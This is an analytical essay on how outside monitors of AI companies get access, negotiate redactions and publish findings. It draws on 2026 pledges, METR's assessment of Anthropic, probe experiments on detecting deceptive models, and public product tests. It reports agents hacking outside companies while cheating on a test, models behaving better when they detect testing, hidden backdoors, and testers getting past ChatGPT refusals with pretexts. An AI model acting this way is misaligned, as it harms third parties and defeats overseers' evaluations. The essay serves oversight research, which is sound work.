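# Adversarial and collaborative relationships between AI safety monitors and the companies they assess

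## The outside monitors of AI companies and the stances they can take

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test those models themselves and publish some of their findings. A new model often comes with a system card, a document that reports test results. Some companies also write a risk report, which is the company's own argument about how dangerous its models are and how well it contains the danger. The companies know the weakness of this self-assessment. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as admitting that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

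A monitor is any person or body outside an AI company that assesses its products or safety practices, whatever the method. Examples include a government laboratory with access to an unreleased model and a reporter comparing two versions of a company's safety policy. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year, gives several reasons for having outside monitors, including that they can verify companies' claims about their models and improve the models' safety by acting as "a constructive partner" to the developer. These two jobs are in tension because someone who checks claims may have to announce that one is false, while someone who helps fix safeguards needs the company to keep answering questions.

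### Who does the monitoring

The field of AI evaluation is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. A looser group of people assesses the companies by other means.

- Specialist research organisations produce test results, reviews of companies' risk reports and investigations of incidents. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, does all three. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and SecureBio tests what models know about biology.
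- Government institutes such as AISI produce measurements of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards, partly for the public and partly to inform their own governments.
- Commercial firms produce assessments for a client. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards.
- Academics produce published audits of systems already in use, and much of the method that everyone else borrows.
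- Campaign groups such as The Midas Project produce public records of promises that companies made and, in the group's view, broke.
- Raters produce grades for people who will never read a technical report. Common Sense Media rates AI products for families, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety in its AI Safety Index.
- Journalists produce disclosures, often of things the company had preferred to keep quiet.

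An evaluator is a monitor that tests models or examines safety practices, usually by agreement with the company. An auditor is a monitor that checks a company against a stated standard and issues a conclusion that others may rely on. Hardly any AI safety monitors are auditors in the full sense yet. AISI judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Faculty, it conceded that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). An outsider can still audit a company against its own published policy, but that audit is limited because the company wrote the policy and can rewrite it.

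An evaluator usually starts by putting a set of questions or scenarios to the model and analysing the responses, either to find out what the model can do or to catch it misbehaving. AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first is automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and can cover many subjects at low accuracy. If those turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new ways round the safeguards. A large jump in capability triggers the last tier, which can take several weeks. In this tier, domain experts probe the model at length, and researchers may measure how much it helps human volunteers with a task.

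Good test results still leave much unknown about a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results that hold much beyond the setting of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. For both reasons, evaluators ask not only for the finished model but also for information about how the company trained it, what it did during internal use and what the staff noticed. Only the company can provide that information, so a monitor's relationship with the company affects what evidence it can get.

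### Working without consent and working by agreement

A monitor takes an adversarial stance when it works without the company's consent and relies on publicity, law or customers to bring about change. Its stance is collaborative when it works by agreement with the company, usually in exchange for access or an early hearing.

Outside monitors can scrutinize a company using only public documents, as a 2025 article shows. On the day Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with the company's 2023 safety policy. That policy sorted models into numbered risk levels and promised to define level four by the time any model reached level three. Anthropic was now applying level-three protections, but the detailed definition it had promised was missing. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. After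 publication, the company pointed out that its current policy does set capability thresholds for level four. Obsolete added this response and clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's site discussed the change. The article's main complaint narrowed to the absence of the "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had originally promised.

An adversarial monitor can still communicate with the company it assesses, and does not need a contract to do so. Obsolete gave Anthropic something close to a right of reply, which lets a company correct facts and comment before publication but not change the conclusions. Security researchers have a related custom called coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell the company about a flaw privately and set a date after which they will make it public.

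Academic writers have mostly classified monitors by whether they have a contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) distinguishes internal audits by a company's own staff, contracted audits by outsiders who have an agreement with the company, and uncontracted audits by outsiders who don't. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021) describes an audit done by agreement with pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job applicants, and calls the arrangement a "cooperative audit". The outside team gets the company's help and inside information but aims to stay independent. The term is useful because it names a combination of cooperation and independence that a simple division into friends and critics leaves out.

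### Four choices inside a stance

Even the contract determines less about a monitor's stance than it seems to. The stance combines four choices, and a monitor can make each of them differently.

The first thing to establish about an outside monitor is whether the company consents to the assessment, because this limits the evidence the monitor can gather. Without consent, a monitor generally has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The most extensive access is employee-level access, which only the company can grant. It gives the monitor access to internal tools, documents and staff close to that of the company's own risk assessors.

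Some monitors charge the company they assess, some are funded by grants or taxes, and some work unpaid but receive things of value. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. NPR found that METR discloses that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial", so even unpaid monitors can have incentives. Anthropic pays Accenture, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The worry behind all such arrangements is capture, the process by which a monitor comes to serve the interests of the company it assesses. Capture can happen through money, but also through friendship, shared offices and the hope of being invited back.

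Companies can have different degrees of control over what a monitor publishes, and these are easy to confuse. Editorial control is the power to approve, block or rewrite the monitor's work. A redaction right is narrower: the company can have specified kinds of confidential information removed from a report but can't change the conclusions. Which of these a company has can matter more than whether it pays the monitor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model of September 2026, under an unpaid agreement, yet Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

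Tone, the last of the four, is the easiest to see and probably the worst guide to the other three. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its opening is friendly. METR quotes Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence, which was to avoid helping rival developers, and grants that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read much of the evidence. But METR published its main conclusions freely and told readers at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The politeness did readers no harm, but the redactions did, because nobody outside can now check how well the conclusions follow from the evidence.

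Auditors can evidently criticize a company harshly while being paid by it, at least when the company has publicly promised to complete the audit. An example from outside AI safety is the audit of its effect on civil rights that Facebook commissioned and paid for in 2018. Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, led the audit. The final report, published in July 2020, described some of Facebook's decisions as serious setbacks for civil rights.

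The four choices may be hard to separate in practice. A company that can refuse consent may ask for something in return for giving it, such as a say over the text or a gentler manner from the monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can come close to dictating terms. The examples above suggest that the link is strong but not fixed. METR has worked with the same company, unpaid and by consent, under two quite different rules about who could alter the text. Labels such as "independent" or "partner" do not show what a monitor gives up for access, so it is worth asking about case by case.

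### The pledges of September 2026

Evaluators had tested unreleased models by agreement since at least 2023, mostly in short engagements before a launch. In the autumn of 2026, a run of accidents and a set of promises made the terms of this work a public question.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during its own tests, and in early September it reported another case. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and Reuters journalists revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website and that company officials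 had kept quiet about it.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps, set out in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first was to use embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems. The second and third were coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments. Under the first step, each frontier company would give a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of models (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during and after training. Amodei also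 wrote that the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He wrote that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", with details to follow. Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said it wants assessors to control their findings and companies to be able to protect sensitive information. That last condition gives companies a lot of discretion, and the facts they most want to protect may be the ones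 that show how risky a model is.

The third promise covered more companies but committed them to less. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. A company could meet that wording with an outsider who never enters its offices. It could also choose an evaluator, who, unlike an auditor, doesn't need a standard to check against.

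In October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations, which it presented as support for its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and accepted that the pilots plausibly satisfied the accord, but argued that they fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge because the access was narrower than an employee's. That criticism looks right on the published terms, under which OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, according to each evaluation's needs.

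In November, Amodei (2026) went beyond asking for pledges and outlined legislation for frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

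## Deciding how much access the question needs

Outsiders who see more often judge more accurately, as the companies assumed in their pledges of September 2026, but the gain differs greatly from question to question. To provide access, the company has to commit staff time and expose secrets. The monitor may have to wait or accept limits on what it can publish.

A monitor can miss a danger that exists (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access reduces false negatives because evaluators can use methods that draw out hidden abilities. More time and background information also reduce false positives, since evaluators can repeat a surprising test and work out what caused the result.

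The same paper separates three things that are often lumped together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator gets. A company can grant one freely and restrict another. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can mostly run tests they already have. Access to the model's internals would probably have helped Apollo and AISI little without the time to use it.

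### What each level of access can settle

Public documents can settle whether a company did what it promised in public, which is how Obsolete caught Anthropic's missing definition of level four. They are much weaker evidence of what happens inside the company, because the company chooses which figures to publish. In 2026 several outsiders tried to work out from published figures how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied standard economic models to the company's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The result implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate holds only if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which no outsider could check, and others at METR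 disagreed with the conclusion.

Another published figure, a fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's Mythos model, was hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives the most straightforward reading as AI helping as much as if every technical employee did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and calls that very unlikely. Loosely defined company figures can therefore produce false positives. Careful wording can also produce false negatives. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version added that exceeding two was plausible.

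Black-box access is enough to establish that a danger exists, because a single response containing instructions for a weapon proves that the model can give them out. Failing to find a danger is much weaker evidence that none exists. If the product is already on sale, the company's filters may hide what the model could do, and query limits may leave the monitor with too few runs. Black-box access before release lets the findings influence the decision to launch, but no evaluator can cover all possible inputs, so the results depend on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour.

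Some black-box arrangements include the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps an evaluator tell whether a model that fails a task can't do it, or is refusing or holding back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

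Companies can also supply a version without safeguards. This might be a "helpful-only" model, which has not been through the training that teaches it to refuse, or the ordinary model with its input and output filters switched off. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, but it gives a better idea of what someone could get from the model after beating the safeguards. Comparing it with the ordinary version indicates how much the safeguards contribute. A false negative remains possible if the model has a skill that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. A false positive is also easy, because a reader may take the score of the model without safeguards as a measure of the danger of the product on sale.

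Fine-tuning, or training the model further on data the evaluator chooses, can bring out such latent skills and gives a firmer upper limit on what the model can do. It is most useful where customers can also fine-tune the model, since they could bring out the same skills. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access, along with a partial view of the internals. That view might include log-probabilities, which record how likely each word was according to the model and let an evaluator estimate performance from fewer runs. White-box access adds gradients and the full set of activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text), and lets evaluators alter the model's internal states. Evaluators have used such methods to uncover dangerous behaviour that input-output testing missed.

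These tools can also mislead evaluators. Fine-tuning may teach the model a skill it didn't have, and a detector that reads activations may respond to a quirk of its training examples. Companies worry about these tools with good reason, because log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Letting evaluators work on site, or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers, reduces that risk.

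To learn what the company did, a monitor needs access to records and staff, which the kinds of access described so far don't include. Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn, full internal test reports show whether the company published only its favorable results, and staff can explain what the numbers mean. Even a very limited disclosure can be useful. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and did so while revealing almost nothing confidential.

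The false negatives at this level come from whatever the company leaves out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working through seven agreed questions after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They could study what the agents had done, but they couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun it to test an explanation. False positives come partly from staff impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had tentative reasons to think that even those estimates were too high.

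Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three packages:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, for minor updates or models that pose little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

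The packages give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, which they have lacked. But the packages are less useful for deciding what access to ask for, because they tie access mostly to how capable the model is. A monitor checking whether a company properly tested a minor update needs the test records, even if the update is harmless.

### When more data can replace access

Charnock and colleagues doubt that a monitor can make up for refused access with more effort. They accept that log-probabilities or better information can partly offset a short evaluation, but conclude that the different parts of access are not substitutes for one another, since a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs even with all the training data. Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off between access and effort in an experiment.

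Their simulated auditor is a small neural network called a probe, which receives whatever an auditor could obtain from the target model and outputs a verdict. The researchers vary the probe's access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds its raw scores, then its hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the size of the probe. They train the probe 64 times at every combination of the three and record how well it does. Then they draw level curves, which join combinations that perform equally well. Where a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can trade one for the other. If more of a resource never leads to a better curve, adding more is a waste.

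The experiments tested the probe on three kinds of audit. In the fairness audit, it estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, $|E[f(x) \mid A=1] - E[f(x) \mid A=0]|$, across 1,650 small classifiers. The manipulation audit used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible while reversing the prediction. In the lying audit, the probe assessed replies from four open language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, some of which had instructions to deceive that were hidden from the probe.

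The table shows the gains. Fairness results are reductions in average error. The other two use AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, with all but the smaller probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
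| Manipulation | +0.08 from raw scores, +0.06 from the last hidden layer, +0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lying | +0.13 from the hidden layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each further one | +0.17 without hidden layers, about +0.06 with them | At most +0.035, given 3,000 transcripts |

In a fairness audit, data can almost completely replace deeper access to the model. The fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, and with 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor did well from those outputs alone. A company can't prevent such an audit unless it blocks the queries.

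By contrast, an auditor trying to detect manipulation from only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. This is a serious limit on black-box work, because outputs alone may not reveal whether a company is passing on the model's real answers. Even with every layer visible, the average score was only about 0.7.

In lie detection, more transcripts can substitute to some extent for access to a model's hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Deeper layers added so little that an auditor who demanded complete white-box access for this job would mostly be wasting its bargaining power. But the tradeoff varied between models. On Mistral's model,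 more data could make up for the missing layers, and deeper layers kept helping, so a rule based on one company's model could easily be wrong for another's.

The most worrying result from Goyal and colleagues was that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the scores for two of the models were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. When the probe could see hidden layers, more data lowered the average score slightly, plausibly because the probe fitted more closely to the kind of lie it was trained on. A monitor with full access and a high test score could therefore still miss most of the lies that matter.

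I would not carry these exact figures over to a frontier model. The classifiers in two of the experiments had only five input features, and "compute" refers to the size of a tiny probe rather than machine time. Training the probe also required knowing which replies were lies, and a monitor will rarely have 3,000 labelled transcripts from an unreleased model. The scores are also lower bounds, as Goyal and colleagues note, because a better method might do more with the same resources. The general pattern still seems likely to hold: data can replace access only when the outputs differ depending on the answer.

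### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of those experiments measured the value of documents and interviews. The best example of what these sources can add is METR's assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Testing a model could not have answered that question, because it concerned how fast a company improves its models. The answer matters because a strong feedback loop could produce dangerous capabilities suddenly.

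METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length METR's summary of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency over time, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject met METR often and did analysis for it. Anthropic declined a few requests as too sensitive.

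Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. In that respect it had less access than an ordinary evaluator gets before a launch. A monitor therefore doesn't have to go through the levels of access in order. METR skipped the middle ones because they had little bearing on its question.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI devised to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence as well, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been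 surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval looks too narrow. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

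The inside information changed the estimate only a little. According to thezvi, the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier system card. The explanation changed more. From the released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised that possibility from public data, suggesting that later models might fall back towards the trend if Mythos Preview owed its leap to an unusually large training run.

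METR could check this against three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It could also place them on a timeline by when most employees gained access. These models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single leap, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It needed the company's records for both findings.

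Records could not remove some doubts. Forecasting AI Futures had also warned that Anthropic might tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. METR, by contrast, suggested that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals, but it had neither run the models nor produced the scores it used. METR listed further reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration, including the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers and an unusually slow early period at Anthropic. It might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen again.

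The interviews and polls were useful mainly for suggesting competing explanations for the acceleration. In informal polls using emoji reactions, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated that as very loose evidence, and a monitor that took it at face value would have overstated the acceleration about sixfold. One researcher said that colleagues now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

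METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no strong evidence of any. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If Anthropic had stopped sharing documents halfway through, METR might have published a different answer with no way of knowing it was wrong. Partial access carries this risk, especially when the company chooses what to share.

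### The cost of the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The public version omits most of the key evidence, including the detailed description of the data. According to thezvi, it also omits the analysis of bottlenecks, on which the most alarming conclusion depends. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

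Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drove the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised that it would publish its own analysis.

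The critics mostly accept that some secrecy was necessary. The commentator thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but considered a heavily redacted report better than none. Thezvi also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Brinsa objects that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. Brinsa also objects to delays in disclosure because, if models help to build their successors, any delay reduces the time in which oversight could be useful.

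I find McCandlish's argument fairly convincing as a reason not to publish the evidence, but it is a poor reason for letting only one outside organisation see it. A roadmap is dangerous if a rival developer gets it, and neither a second evaluator nor a congressional committee is a rival developer. McCandlish's post does not discuss sharing the evidence with bodies like these.

Deep access does not always require withholding this much important information. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly noted otherwise. The difference is probably due to the subject. Competitors would want to know why a company is getting faster, but evidence about whether AI agents might misbehave inside it, while embarrassing, wouldn't help them much.

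### Choosing the least access that will do

One workable rule is for the monitor to list the explanations that are still open and request the least evidence that would distinguish between them. For METR, the open explanations were a single leap and a lasting change of pace. The scores and dates of a few unreleased models could help to distinguish them, and white-box access to those models would have added little. A monitor can check whether a hiring tool favours one group from its outputs alone, and may not need the company's help. But outputs may never be enough to show whether a company passes on its model's real answers, so a monitor investigating that should ask for access to the model's internals from the start.

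The access a monitor needs also depends on whether it expects to report that a danger exists or that it is absent or small. One good example proves that a danger exists, so a monitor can begin with black-box access and stop when it finds one. To report that a danger is absent or small, the monitor has to rule out that filters, weak prompting or latent skills hid it from the tests. That usually requires fine-tuning access, a version of the model without safeguards, or both, with enough time to use them.

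It is better for a monitor to request a specific item than a level of access. "The log-probabilities for these 500 replies" or "the date on which staff began to use each model" is easier for a company to grant than "grey-box access", and harder to refuse without giving a reason. Before accepting an item, the monitor should check whether it can publish it or at least show it to someone else, because evidence that nobody else may see persuades only people who already trust the monitor. If the company refuses and more data can't make up for the missing item, the monitor should limit its claim to what its evidence supports and name the item it was refused.

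## Testing and criticising without the company's permission

Anyone can buy an AI company's products, read its published policies and compare it with its rivals. A monitor that works only from these sources chooses its own question, timing and wording, and the company can't end the work by withdrawing access. However, the monitor has thinner evidence and usually faces any legal trouble alone.

### Testing products on sale

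Public testers usually start by choosing a kind of user to imitate, such as a 13-year-old who mentions self-harm. They open an account that fits that user, write prompts in advance and send each one many times, because a chatbot may give a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. They score the replies against definitions they set beforehand. They also need to save the full transcripts with the date, settings and product version, since the company can change the product at any time.

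The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tested ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission for its August 2025 report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

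The conversations show that a child could get such answers. The percentage doesn't estimate how often ordinary teenagers get harmful replies, because CCDH picked prompts that were likely to produce them and the API doesn't necessarily have the same protections as the app.

Public tests can also affect companies that the testers never dealt with. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual fetishes with them. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer, which a test of single questions would have missed. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety review, then resumed sales within weeks.

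Amazon has since begun to require approval for AI toys and has removed most unapproved chatbot toys aimed at children, according to *AI safety*, a news feed from AIAIAI.FYI. Consumer tests may have contributed to that decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The evidence for a causal link is much stronger with FoloToy, because both companies acted within days of the report and on the product it named.

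### Checking companies against their promises

A monitor can track a company's commitments without testing its models. The monitor saves a dated copy of each policy and picks out the promises that are specific enough to break. It notes what would trigger each promise, such as a model reaching a certain risk level. When the trigger occurs, the monitor looks in the company's release documents for evidence that the company did what it promised.

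The Midas Project, a campaign group founded by Tyler Johnston, specialises in criticising AI companies without their permission. Its first campaign, in 2024, targeted Cognition, which makes a coding agent. The group could find no published safety policy from Cognition, and the company didn't answer its emails. The group then started a petition and asked the public to contact Cognition directly about the missing policy.

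By 2026, The Midas Project could appeal to California's SB 53. The law, in force since January of that year, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fortune (2026) reports that in February The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

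OpenAI answered that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both high cyber capability and the ability to act on its own over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model had the second ability. OpenAI had explained this in the model's safety report.

Neither side's reading is absurd, but a company that decides what its own rule means in the same document that announces the release has a strong incentive to choose the lenient reading. The Midas Project couldn't enforce the law, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Its complaint was useful mainly because it gave the attorney general a specific allegation to examine and put OpenAI's interpretation on record, which will make it harder for OpenAI to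 adopt a different one later.

Trackers can check little when a company's promises are vague. Papadatos (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores cover only what the companies wrote. A company could keep every promise in a framework that scored 18% and still do little about most of the risks the criteria cover.

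Companies can also withdraw promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A tracker with good archives can make sure people notice such changes, but it has much less power to stop them, because a company that rewrites a voluntary pledge before the conditions for a pause are met hasn't broken it.

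### Grading companies against each other

Few people will read twelve safety frameworks, but many will look at a table of grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of the best-known one. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
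- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. They organised the results into grading sheets for a panel of seven outside experts. Each expert graded the domains that matched their expertise against absolute standards, from A+ to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

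The table shows the new scores, out of 4.3, alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
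| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

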